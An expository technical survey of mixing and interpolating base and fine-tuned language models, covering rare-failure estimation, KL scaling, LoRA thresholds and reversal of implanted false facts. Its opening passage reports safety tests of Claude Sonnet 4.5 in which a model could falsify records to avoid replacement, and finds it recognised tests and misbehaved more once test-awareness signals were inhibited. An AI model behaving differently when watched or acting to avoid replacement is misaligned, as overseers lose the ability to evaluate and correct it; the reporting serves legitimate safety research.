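Anthropic used the technique to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes mixing the model with an earlier snapshot from its training, and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The tests were artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Sonnet 4.5 already said more often than the earlier models that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification raised the rate further and often made the remark come earlier. In one example, at a retained fraction of 2, the amplified system said that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had only analysed the situation.

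Anthropic takes such examples to suggest that Sonnet 4.5 may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so, which resembles suppression. Amplification alone is weak evidence for this, because multiplying a slight tendency to mention tests could produce the remark even when the model had recognised nothing. Anthropic had stronger evidence from changing the model's internal activations. When its researchers inhibited signals associated with being tested, the model mentioned tests less often. With some of these signals inhibited, it also misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of one set of scenarios, compared with none before. Inhibiting random signals caused no misbehaviour.

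Amplification also made Sonnet 4.5 blunter. It sometimes began replies to mistaken users by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from training against flattery, taken too far. But the comparison with Sonnet 4 includes every difference between the two releases, so it cannot show which round of training caused a change.

When a model has been trained on false facts, comparing its outputs with the original model's can reveal the subject of the training more readily than its effect on belief. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary web text, without generating anything, and record which tokens gain the most probability from fine-tuning. They applied this to a model trained on false claims about baking cakes and about comments in computer code. Words such as "cake" and "culinary" gained probability even on unrelated text, as did fragments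 of capitalized words from the training documents' headings. An amplified model that constantly talks about cakes may therefore show only what its training documents were about. Kocher and colleagues also note that if such tokens start out very unlikely, amplification may make the text incoherent before they appear.

### Going past the base model to count rare failures

When α is below 0, mixing moves the output past the base model, in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses this to make a protein-design model less likely to produce toxic proteins, by mixing the model with a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins and steering away from the copy. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, go past the base model to measure failures that fine-tuning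 has made very rare.

In their main example, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has to write a line of code that compares two secret passwords or keys. A plain equality test is a security flaw, because the time it takes can leak information about the secret. The base model seldom makes this mistake, and a version fine-tuned on secure code makes it even less often. Two thousand attempts from each model would typically contain no failures, so they would not show how rare failures are or whether fine-tuning helped.

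The researchers therefore make the failure common, measure its rate there, and extrapolate to where it is rare. Their α is 0 at the base model and −1 at the fine-tuned one, so the retained fraction is their α with the sign reversed. At a retained fraction of −4.5, the mixed system failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12 per cent. Across part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate falls in roughly a straight line as the retained fraction rises. If the rate dropped fivefold for each unit (an invented figure), the base model, 4.5 units away, would fail about once in 12,000 attempts, and the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, about once in 58,000.

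One way to find the slope of the line is to measure the failure rate at several values of α. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, using a model and a copy whose refusals had been removed. Reichherzer and colleagues get the slope from one batch of sampled replies. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so its proportional change is the average proportional change in those probabilities, weighted by how often each reply occurs. The researchers can calculate the change for each sampled failure from the token probabilities the two models have already produced.

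In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured failure rate. Some of the measured rates were as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, so the same accuracy may not hold for long conversations. The straight line is also only an empirical pattern, because the failure rate of whole replies need not follow a simple curve even though each token's log-odds change linearly with α.

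Mixing can also amplify some of a model's failures and miss others. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numskull" once in a million. If the less safe copy only ever says "numskull", mixing in more of it makes that word common, and working backwards gives a rate of one in a million, which leaves out the more frequent insult. Something similar happened in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests on longer code. Only one of the target model's eight failures matched a program in the amplified batch, and the estimate was about eight times too low.

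An established alternative, importance sampling, also draws failures from a less safe model but weights each one by how likely the target model was to write it. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), this can match direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it depends even more than the straight-line estimate on drawing the failures that the target model itself would produce. In another of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, the amplified batch contained none of the target's failing programs. Weighting gave a rate nearly 80 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was 31 per cent too high.

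The same approach could measure how often a Madrid model still relies on Paris in longer replies, such as travel plans, where the old answer can appear in many forms. The base model mentions Paris often, so the mixture would not need to extrapolate beyond it. Even a precise rate would not show whether the model's belief had changed, since both suppression and revision could make Paris extremely rare.

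### KL divergence as a common scale

The same α can represent very different amounts of change in different fine-tuned models. Suppose a second Madrid model moves every logit in the same direction as the first but twice as far. Its margin falls from 3 to −7 instead of to −2, so its return point is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The two mixtures give identical probabilities at their return points, so the lower value reflects only the larger logit change and doesn't show that the second model buried the original answer deeper.

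To compare different fine-tunes, Reichherzer and colleagues measure how far the mixture's output has moved from the base model's. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(α) = average of log[p_α(reply) / p_base(reply)]

where the average is over replies that the mixture itself writes. If mixture and base model give every reply the same probability, the divergence is 0. It grows as the mixture writes things that the base model would find unlikely. For the three-word vocabulary, the first Madrid model has a divergence of 2.29 at α = 1 and 0.51 at α = 0.5, so half the retained fraction gives less than a quarter of the divergence. At the return points of 0.6 and 0.3, both Madrid models have a divergence of 0.83.

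Real fine-tunes rarely differ only in how far training moved the weights, so the researchers checked the KL divergence scale on six adapters for the same base model, three trained toward secure code and three toward the flaw. The six failure curves rose at very different speeds when plotted against α, but they nearly coincided when plotted against KL divergence, even as the failure rate changed by a factor of about 10,000.

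The divergence is also easy to estimate, because every token contributes to it and no one has to label replies as failures. Reichherzer and colleagues use it to choose a point for their one labelled batch before the failure rate starts to level off. They still extrapolate in α, because that is the variable that gives a straight line.

KL divergence needs some care as a scale for return points because it counts every change in the output, including style. If a Madrid model had also learned to write in capitals, its divergence would be much larger at the same answer margin, and "Paris" would seem to return much further from the base model. An experimenter could reduce this effect by measuring the divergence only over short answers in a fixed format. The six adapters also shared a prompt and a type of failure, so nobody yet knows whether curves for different false facts would line up as well.

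### The base model's share of the answer

Interpolating weights produces a single network that computes its own answer, whereas mixing outputs runs both full models at every step, so "Paris" can return because the base model contributes it. At α = 0.5, the margin in the running example is half of 3 plus half of −2, or +0.5. The base model contributes +1.5 and the fine-tuned model −1. The fine-tuned model's own margin stays negative throughout, and the result would be the same if that model had lost every trace of the original answer.

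Mixing outputs requires only a shared vocabulary, so the two models do not need a common origin. An experimenter could mix the outputs of the two separately trained networks whose weights Rofin and colleagues could not usefully interpolate, and one network's answers would return as its share increased. A smooth return under output mixing is therefore no evidence that two models store facts in similar ways.

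A halfway model made by interpolating weights also has its own activations, so a researcher can apply a truthfulness probe to it or intervene on its internal states, whereas a mixture has only the separate activations of its two parent models.

Tests of inference are also harder to interpret because both models condition on the text the mixture has already written. Suppose a user asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in and which language to practise for a visit. If the base model's contribution puts "Paris" into the first sentence, the fine-tuned model may then give more probability to "French" because of that word, even though it might have recommended Spanish on its own. Asking about the language in a separate conversation, without naming any city, reduces this effect, but the base model still contributes directly to the probability of "French".

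Liu, Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of mixing on the Zephyr models, using values of α from 0 to 2 and a general test of chat quality. Combining the weights worked and avoided running two models, but the replies scored somewhat lower than those from mixing the output probabilities. The researchers did not test whether particular facts returned at different values of α.

That comparison would be useful for false facts, because output mixing shows the effect of simply adding the two models' preferences. If "Paris" returned at 0.6 under output mixing but at 0.85 under weight interpolation, the base model's preference alone could not explain the earlier return, although undoing 15 per cent of the weight change might still have rebuilt the answer.

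## Why answers can flip suddenly when weights change smoothly

A model's answer can switch from "Madrid" to "Paris" within a narrow range of retained fractions, even though its weights and probabilities change smoothly along the whole line. Arithmetic explains part of this abruptness. This is easiest to see in output mixing, where the margin between two one-token answers changes linearly.

### Return point and width

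Suppose the base model favours the original answer by a margin of m₀, and the fine-tuned model favours the new answer by m₁, with both numbers positive. Output mixing averages the two models' log-probabilities, with weights set by α. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proves that this is the best compromise between two models in a precise sense: it minimises the weighted sum of the mixture's KL divergences from them. For one-token answers log Z cancels, which leaves the straight line described earlier:

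m(α) = (1 − α)m₀ − αm₁ = m₀ − α(m₀ + m₁)

In this notation, the earlier formula for the return point becomes α* = m₀/(m₀ + m₁).

To see how abrupt the change is, take the original answer's share of the probability that the two answers have between them. This share equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)). It is 10 per cent when the margin is −2.2 and 90 per cent when the margin is +2.2, so the margin has to change by 4.4 in between. Since the margin changes by m₀ + m₁ over the whole line, the share goes from 10 to 90 per cent over a width of

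4.4 / (m₀ + m₁)

The table compares two invented pairs of models. In pair A the margins are 4 and 6, and in pair B they are 8 and 12.

| α | Margin, pair A | Original answer's share, pair A | Margin, pair B | Original answer's share, pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% | −12 | under 0.001% |
| 0.6 | −2 | 12% | −4 | 2% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 27% | −2 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
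| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 8 | 99.97% |

Both pairs have a return point of 0.4, but the width is 0.44 for pair A and 0.22 for pair B. The original answer returns more suddenly in pair B only because both of its models are more confident. The Eiffel Tower example has margins of 3 and 2, so its width is 0.88, and the fine-tuned model still gives "Paris" a 12 per cent share.

An experimenter can change the sharpness without changing either model. Text generators usually have a temperature setting, which divides every logit by a chosen number before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles all the margins, so pair A would produce exactly pair B's curve. The width also doesn't show how fine-tuning changed the answer. In the earlier toy model with weights k and g, the margin was 3 − 6α under both suppression and belief revision, so the width is 0.73 for both.

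### When the formula holds for weights

A change in the weights affects an answer only by shifting the logits, as *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out in proposing to add such shifts directly. If keeping half of the weight change always produced half of each shift, interpolating weights and mixing outputs would give the same probabilities. For small changes this is roughly true. Near the base model, the margin is

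m(α) = m(0) + α·m′(0) + R(α), where |R(α)| ≤ ½Cα²

Here m′(0) is the rate at which the margin starts to change, and C is the greatest curvature of the margin anywhere on the line. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for a model's activations as the strength of a LoRA adapter increases. Halving the strength reduces the largest possible error to a quarter of its size.

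An experimenter who has measured the margin at both ends can estimate the margin between them more accurately by drawing a straight line through the two measurements. The true margin differs from this line by at most C/8, where C is the maximum curvature. For pair A, a curvature of up to 8 could shift the margin by at most 1 and the return point by at most 0.1.

The curvature arises partly because fine-tuning changes several quantities that the network multiplies together. In a common type of layer, the gated linear unit, the input passes through two weight matrices, the layer multiplies the two results, and a third matrix transforms the product. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out the first-order effect of changing all three matrices, and the terms they leave out grow with the square of the change. These terms would matter if, for example,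 fine-tuning taught one layer to produce a signal and a later layer to use it. Keeping half of each change would then give only a quarter of the effect. If the whole change in pair A worked this way, the margin would be 4 − 10α², which has the same values at both ends as before, but the original answer would return at 0.63 instead of 0.4.

Kunda and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much the first-order term captures. They trained adapters that made three small models use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. Then, without changing the weights, they added only the first-order effect, averaged over many prompts, to the activations of one layer. The models used a requested style 42.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78.2 per cent with the adapters added to the weights. The difference reflects more than curvature, because the first-order version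 acted on a single layer and made the same change for every prompt. When the researchers combined several adapters, they also trained correction terms to bring the outputs closer to the mixed log-probabilities. They would not have needed these terms if combining the weights already produced those log-probabilities.

Direct measurements of straightness come mostly from models trained from scratch. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) followed the logits along the line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights and measured how much their path turned in total, which they call its Gauss length. The path was often close to straight, though it tended to bend more when training had moved the weights further. Fine-tuning usually moves weights much less than training from scratch does, which favours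 the approximation.

A straight path does not guarantee a gradual flip, because Gauss length does not measure how fast the logits move along the path. If all the logits barely moved until α = 0.5 and then covered the rest of a straight path by α = 0.6, the Gauss length would be zero but the answer would flip abruptly.

Two studies of language models also found smooth changes, though neither followed competing answers along the line. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes 36 models made by interpolating between Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna, which was also built from Llama 2. When the researchers plotted the models by the probabilities they assigned to a large set of texts, the grid of weights appeared as a continuous grid. The plot had only two dimensions, so it could easily hide a jump in one answer. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training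 of Large Language Models* (2026), token log-probabilities changed almost linearly during reinforcement learning. For most tokens, a straight line explained about 80 per cent of the variation. Those measurements were taken at successive training steps, so they do not show what happens on the straight line between the first and last weights.

### Answers of more than one token

The simple formula can fail for longer answers even in output mixing. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that a token's change in probability depends on the text before it, because the softmax divides by a different total, Z, after each prefix. Two competing answers share a prefix only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, each answer has its own log Z terms, which no longer cancel when the answers are compared.

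Suppose a base model says that the Statue of Liberty is in New York, and fine-tuning teaches it to say Boston. The training data also mentions New Orleans so often that the model now expects "Orleans" after "New". With invented figures, the two models look like this:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of "New" over "Boston" | +4.0 | −1.4 |
| Probability of "York" after "New" | 99% | 1% |
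| Probability of "Orleans" after "New" | 1% | 99% |
| Margin of "New York" over "Boston" | +4.0 | −6.0 |

The margins for the whole answers are the same as in pair A, so the formula predicts a return point of 0.4. But at α = 0.5, "York" and "Orleans" are equally likely after "New", and the log-probability of "York" is −0.7. This is 1.6 higher than the average of the two models' log-probabilities, −2.3, because the averaged probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The extra 1.6 is enough to put "New York" ahead of "Boston" at α = 0.5, and the actual return point is about 0.56.

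Answers that differ in only one token, at the same position, avoid this problem. For example, if "inverse square" and "inverse cube" share every token but the last, only the last token affects the margin. When answers differ in other ways, an experimenter can calculate the output-mixing curve token by token and compare the weight-interpolation curve with it instead of with a straight line.

### Top answers and averages

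Many experiments record only the answer a model ranks first, which makes any smooth crossing look like a step. Both pairs in the first table would give the new answer above α = 0.4 and the original answer below it, so their records would be identical. Even if the original answer's share rose only from 49 to 51 per cent across the entire line, the top answer would still switch at a single point.

Averaging over questions has the opposite effect. It makes the change look gradual in the earlier example of 100 answers that each flip abruptly. If their return points follow a bell curve around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.17, the proportion of original answers rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a width of 0.44. A second set of 100 questions, all with the margins of pair A, would produce an almost identical average curve, with the same centre and width, even though each of its answers changes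 gradually.

An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by aligning each curve at its own return point before averaging. The average of the first set would then be a step, while the average of the second would still have a width of 0.44. Curves for different wordings of a question also need to be aligned this way, since each wording may have its own return point.

We can also use the width formula to judge whether a flip is unusually sudden. For the share to go from 10 to 90 per cent over a tenth of the line, m₀ + m₁ would have to be about 44. If the two models were equally confident, each would favour its own answer by odds of more than three billion to one. If the measured margins are much smaller and the share still changes that fast, the margin must have changed unevenly along the line, for some reason other than the models' confidence.

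### Jumps during training

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) studied such sudden changes during training. They fine-tuned small models on ten sentences where the correct next word had a close rival, such as "longing" against "yearning". After every training step, they measured how far the correct word led its rival. In this score, they also gave credit for words with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model.

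When the researchers trained all the weights of SmolLM-360M, a small open model, the probability of "longing" rose little for several steps, then jumped from 50 to 95 per cent in a single step. "Purpose" overtook its rival "meaning" gradually. The embeddings of "longing" and its rival "yearning" are much more alike than those of "purpose" and "meaning", and in this model closer pairs tended to jump more sharply. But the suddenness also depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When the researchers raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00003, "purpose" jumped too.

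The jumps resembled a phase transition, such as water freezing, which suggested that the embeddings might be suddenly reorganising. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni tested this by training LoRA adapters with the embeddings frozen. Several sentences still jumped in Pythia-70M, and all ten did in Llama-3.2-1B, so the jumps don't require the embeddings to move. The jumps disappeared in SmolLM-360M and GPT-2 Medium. The researchers attribute this to slower progress under LoRA, but they have no explanation for the Llama result. They conclude that the jumps come from the softmax, which can turn a steady change in logits into a rapid change in probabilities.

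The experiment with frozen embeddings supports only part of that conclusion. At the step where "longing" jumped, the researchers report that the gap between the two words' logits grew by just 0.009. The softmax cannot turn so small a change into the jump, because raising a probability from 50 to 95 per cent requires the log-odds to rise by 2.9. The researchers calculated the gap after scaling all embeddings to the same length, so it is not the model's real answer margin, which must have changed much more at that step. The experiment shows that an answer can jump without the embeddings reorganising, but it doesn't show how smoothly the real margin changed.

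These were also jumps between discrete training steps. A single large update can take a model all the way through a smooth transition, so interpolating finely between the weights before and after that update might show every intermediate probability.

### A threshold in LoRA updates

Interpolation can also cross a threshold in the weights themselves. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts (its singular values) in different directions (its singular vectors). Suppose a base matrix stretches one direction by 5, and an adapter at full strength stretches a perpendicular direction by 10. When a fraction α of the adapter is retained, the combined matrix stretches these directions by 5 and 10α, so the direction it stretches most changes abruptly at α = 0.5, although every entry changes smoothly.

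Shuttleworth and colleagues had found in 2024 that LoRA can create "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of those in the base matrix. They linked these directions to forgetting. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict the retained fraction at which an intruder appears in each matrix:

α_c = θ̄ / σ₁

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the adapter's full update, and θ̄ is a critical strength that depends on the base matrix's singular values. A few strong directions are enough to cross θ̄, while an update of the same overall size may stay below it if spread over many directions.

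Across 18 adapters for seven base models, the formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82 per cent of the matrices. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold did slightly better, at 83 per cent, but that requires measuring the thresholds first, which the formula does not. The formula also ranked the matrices within an adapter moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.66.

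The thresholds varied widely, as did the point at which the models began to break down:

| Adapter | Median measured threshold | Perplexity at α = 1 | Perplexity at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rank 256, mathematics | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 16, instructions | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached one and a half times the base model's level correlated at 0.86 with the median threshold. To check whether the size of the update was responsible, Xie and Alanwar strengthened only some of the Mistral adapter's matrices. Strengthening those above their thresholds, according to the formula, raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. Changing the other matrices by the same amount raised it only to 39.

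Most sweeps for return points keep α between 0 and 1, and many adapters cross few thresholds in that range. In the Llama and Qwen adapters of rank 256, only 8 to 17 per cent of the matrices contained intruders at full strength. The Mistral adapter had them in 91 per cent, so moving it back to the base model would remove intruders from most of its matrices, many of them at around α = 0.65. If an original answer returned suddenly near that value, the loss of the intruders could be the reason. Halving the learning rate for the Mistral adapter reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91 to 27 per cent and raised the median threshold to 1.49, so this possible cause also depends on the training settings.

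Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity and general skills but did not track individual answers. Implanting the same false fact with LoRA and with full fine-tuning could test the threshold explanation. In two models that Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned, the strongest new direction typically had less than a hundredth of the strength needed to cross the threshold. If the original answer returned as suddenly after full fine-tuning as after LoRA, the sudden return after full fine-tuning would need another explanation.

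### What the shape of a path says about a model

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. The loss fell steadily, and they inferred that the training task was easy. Later researchers found that in deeper image classifiers the loss often stays high for most of the line and drops only near the end. By the same reasoning, that plateau would suggest that the task is hard.

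Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, trace the plateau to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds to its outputs regardless of the input. If the starting weights are close to zero, a network with r layers multiplies r matrices, each scaled by α. The part of the output that depends on the input is therefore scaled by α^r, while a bias in the last layer is scaled only by α.

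For example, suppose a trained network's weights add 5 to the correct class's score and its biases add 1 to a wrong class's score. With four layers, the correct class leads only when 5α⁴ is greater than α, which happens above α = 0.58. With ten layers, it leads only above 0.84. The deeper network therefore gives the wrong answer along most of the line, even though the correct class leads by the same margin in both networks at α = 1.

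In experiments on image classifiers, Wang and colleagues shortened or removed the plateau in the error rate by training without biases. Shrinking the biases by the same power of α as the rest of the output also shortened it considerably without retraining, so the choice of path had produced much of the plateau. The same mechanism is unlikely to operate between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the base weights are far from zero and the signal does not vanish at α = 0. A sweep could still produce a similar delay if two parts of the fine-tuning change grew with different powers of α.

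The shape of the loss curve also turned out to be a poor guide to the quality of the final model. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on small pictures in ten categories. They varied one setting at a time and compared the curve with the final model's accuracy on new pictures. One of the settings was weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training:

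| Weight decay | Loss from starting to trained weights | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None or very little | Rises partway in some runs, falls steadily in others | Below the best |
| 0.0001 | Falls steadily | Below the best |
| 0.0005 | Stays flat, then drops suddenly near the end | Best |
| Higher | Still has a flat stretch | Below the best |

The loss dropped suddenly for both the best model and worse ones. Training on fewer pictures made the loss fall steadily but lowered accuracy. Starting from a network already trained on a large photograph collection also made the loss fall steadily, but it raised accuracy.

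How far the weights travel does not reliably predict the shape of the loss curve either. Lucas and colleagues found that networks whose weights moved further were more likely to have a rise in loss along the line. Yet when Vlaar and Frankle trained with three fixed learning rates, the loss fell steadily at the highest and lowest rates but not at the middle one. If distance controlled the shape, the highest rate should have been the one that interrupted the steady fall.

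These experiments concern average loss in image classifiers, mostly from random starting weights, and Vlaar and Frankle left models like today's language models for future work. They still suggest a control for sweeps on false facts, which is to fine-tune several copies of the base model on the same documents, varying the learning rate and weight decay, and compare the return curves. If the copies answer and reason alike at α = 1 but some curves change suddenly and others gradually, the training settings explain the difference.

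## Restoring answers by removing part of the weight change

A sweep shrinks every part of the fine-tuning change by the same fraction. An experimenter can instead remove the change only from chosen weights, directions or neurons, and check whether the original answer returns while the rest of the model stays as it was. Most experiments of this kind study model editing, which changes single facts by making a calculated adjustment to a few matrices, so the results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

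### Deleting weights and restoring them

Removing part of a weight change can mean two things, and a toy model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model's score for Paris minus its score for Madrid equals k + e, where the weight k stores the Eiffel Tower's location and the weight e is a separate signal that can override it. The base model has k = 3 and e = 0, so it answers "Paris". Training can make it answer "Madrid" through suppression, by setting e to −6, or through belief revision, by changing k to −3.

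| | Suppression | Belief revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | k = 3, e = −6 | k = −3, e = 0 |
| Margin after training | −3 | −3 |
| Margin after restoring the changed weight's base value | +3 | +3 |
| Margin after setting the changed weight to zero | +3 | 0 |

Restoring the weight to its base value brings "Paris" back in both models, as a sweep would. Deleting the weight brings "Paris" back only in the suppression model. The revision model then has no preference, because the deleted weight no longer contributes to any answer.

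The experimenter also has to choose which weight changes to remove using facts other than the one under test. In a network with billions of weights, a search for changes whose removal puts "Paris" ahead of "Madrid" would probably succeed even if the model had lost the fact.

### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. ROME treats one matrix in a middle layer's MLP as a memory that maps inputs, called keys, to outputs, called values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps, which for the Eiffel Tower would be:

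1. Record the matrix's input at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". This is the key, k\*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output, v\*, that would make the model answer "Madrid".
3. Add a rank-one matrix Δ to the original matrix W so that (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

The edit leaves all the other matrices at their base values. It also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that it takes two edits to change both "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and a statement that starts from Seattle.

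MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends the method to about 100 times more facts at once than other approaches could handle. It calculates a small adjustment for each fact and spreads the adjustments over several layers.

### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, investigated whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They used CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false replacement. The replacement for "Marie Curie discovered radium" might be "Marie Curie discovered krypton." They then trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, keeps the weights marked 1 and sets those marked 0 to zero.

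Training imposed three constraints:

- **Restoration:** the original answer's log-probability should exceed the edited answer's by at least 3, which means odds of about 20 to 1.
- **Minimality:** the mask should delete at most 10 per cent of the matrix.
- **Preservation:** the masked model's output probabilities should stay close to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

The first two limits worked as penalties, so a mask could break them, and one final mask deleted 15.3 per cent. For ROME, the researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 edits to other facts of the same ten kinds. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts together, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and tested it on 1,000 other edits.

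| Edit and model | Weights deleted from the layer | Original answer outranks edited one | Top answer matches base model's | Perplexity: base, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
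| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

These figures are for edits not used to train the masks. Without a mask, the original answer outranked the edited one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the mask deleted only 0.9 per cent of the weights in the edited matrices. Masking also repaired much of the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL's general ability, but made Llama slightly worse.

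The researchers then tried the ROME masks on ten kinds of fact that had not appeared in training. The original answer outranked the edited one for 77 per cent of these edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama.

### The attention account

To find out how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's MLP and attention added to the logits of the original and edited answers. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP's contribution was 35 times its normal size (4.55 against 0.13). Attention in later layers also contributed far more to the edited answer than usual. In Llama, the edited layer's contribution changed less, but attention contributions rose sharply much later in the network, around layers 19 to 21.

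The MLPs after the edited layer behaved in broadly similar ways for original and edited facts. The researchers conclude that an edit adds an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers attend to too much, and that this signal overrides the original answer without erasing it. The mask removed the excess attention and left most of the later MLP contributions unchanged.

They also applied the mask while ROME was making its edits, and the edit success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They take this to show that the excess attention is necessary for an edit to work. ROME can change only one matrix, by a fixed formula, so the result shows that ROME depends heavily on the masked weights, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer and might produce the same answer in another way.

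### How strongly the mask supports suppression

The mask contains no copy of the base weights. The researchers used the same mask for every fact and trained it without the facts they tested, so it cannot hold a separate answer for each one. When the mask restores an unseen fact, the answer must come from the remaining weights. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than a sweep, which always ends at the base model. It also resembles the proposed test of task vectors on held-out facts.

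The success rates should be compared with a suitable baseline. The mask was trained to favour original answers over edited ones, which it could do just by weakening the edited answers. If nothing were left of either answer, as in the toy model with a margin of 0, accidental differences might put the original one ahead about half the time. A rate of 82 per cent is impressive against that 50 per cent baseline, but Llama's 59 per cent on new kinds of fact is only 9 points above it.

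The masked models' top answer matched the base model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, which is less likely to happen by accident. But the base model's top answer was often something other than the correct answer. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5 per cent, and the figure reported for Llama is about 0.0025 per cent. A better test would include only facts that the base model states correctly, and count how often the correct answer becomes the top answer again.

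The mask also deleted a good deal of the base model along with the edit, since ROME had changed the deleted weights less than the average weight in the matrix. In a simpler experiment, the researchers either deleted the largest weights in the edited matrix or restored them to their base values. Deleting them reversed far more edits than restoring them did. Restoring those weights already undoes the edit at those positions, so the extra reversals must have come from deleting parts of the base model.

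Suppression also requires the model to keep relying on the original answer elsewhere. Holmov and colleagues did not test this, but they note that ROME and MEMIT edits are known for failing to spread to related facts. Slocum and colleagues found the same weakness in a related editing method. These findings make suppression the better explanation for many single-fact edits, but they are much weaker evidence about a model trained on thousands of documents, which did use its new facts in related tasks.

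*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about edited models. Its method, MEMENTO, leaves the edited model's weights unchanged and learns an addition to the prompt that steers the model toward the answer it gave before the edit. The learned prompt could contain hints about the answer, so this evidence is also strongest for facts that were not used to train the prompt.

### Removing the strongest directions

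An experimenter can reverse some edits without any training. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components, each with a singular value that measures its strength. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an edit strong enough to impose a new answer should show up in the strongest components, so they deleted the top few from the edited matrix. They did this without using the base weights or any information about the edit.

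They tested this on 310 single-fact edits made with ROME and counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the base model's.

| Model | Reversed after deleting one component | Best result | Edited answer still given at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11 deleted) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14 deleted) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15 deleted) | 6.5% |
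| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13 deleted) | 26.1% |

Nothing in this procedure favours the original answer over any other, so it avoids the main weakness of the trained mask. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 11 of the edited matrix's 1,600 components brought back nearly all of the base model's next tokens. When the researchers reversed edits in Llama 3, its scores on six general language tests stayed about the same.

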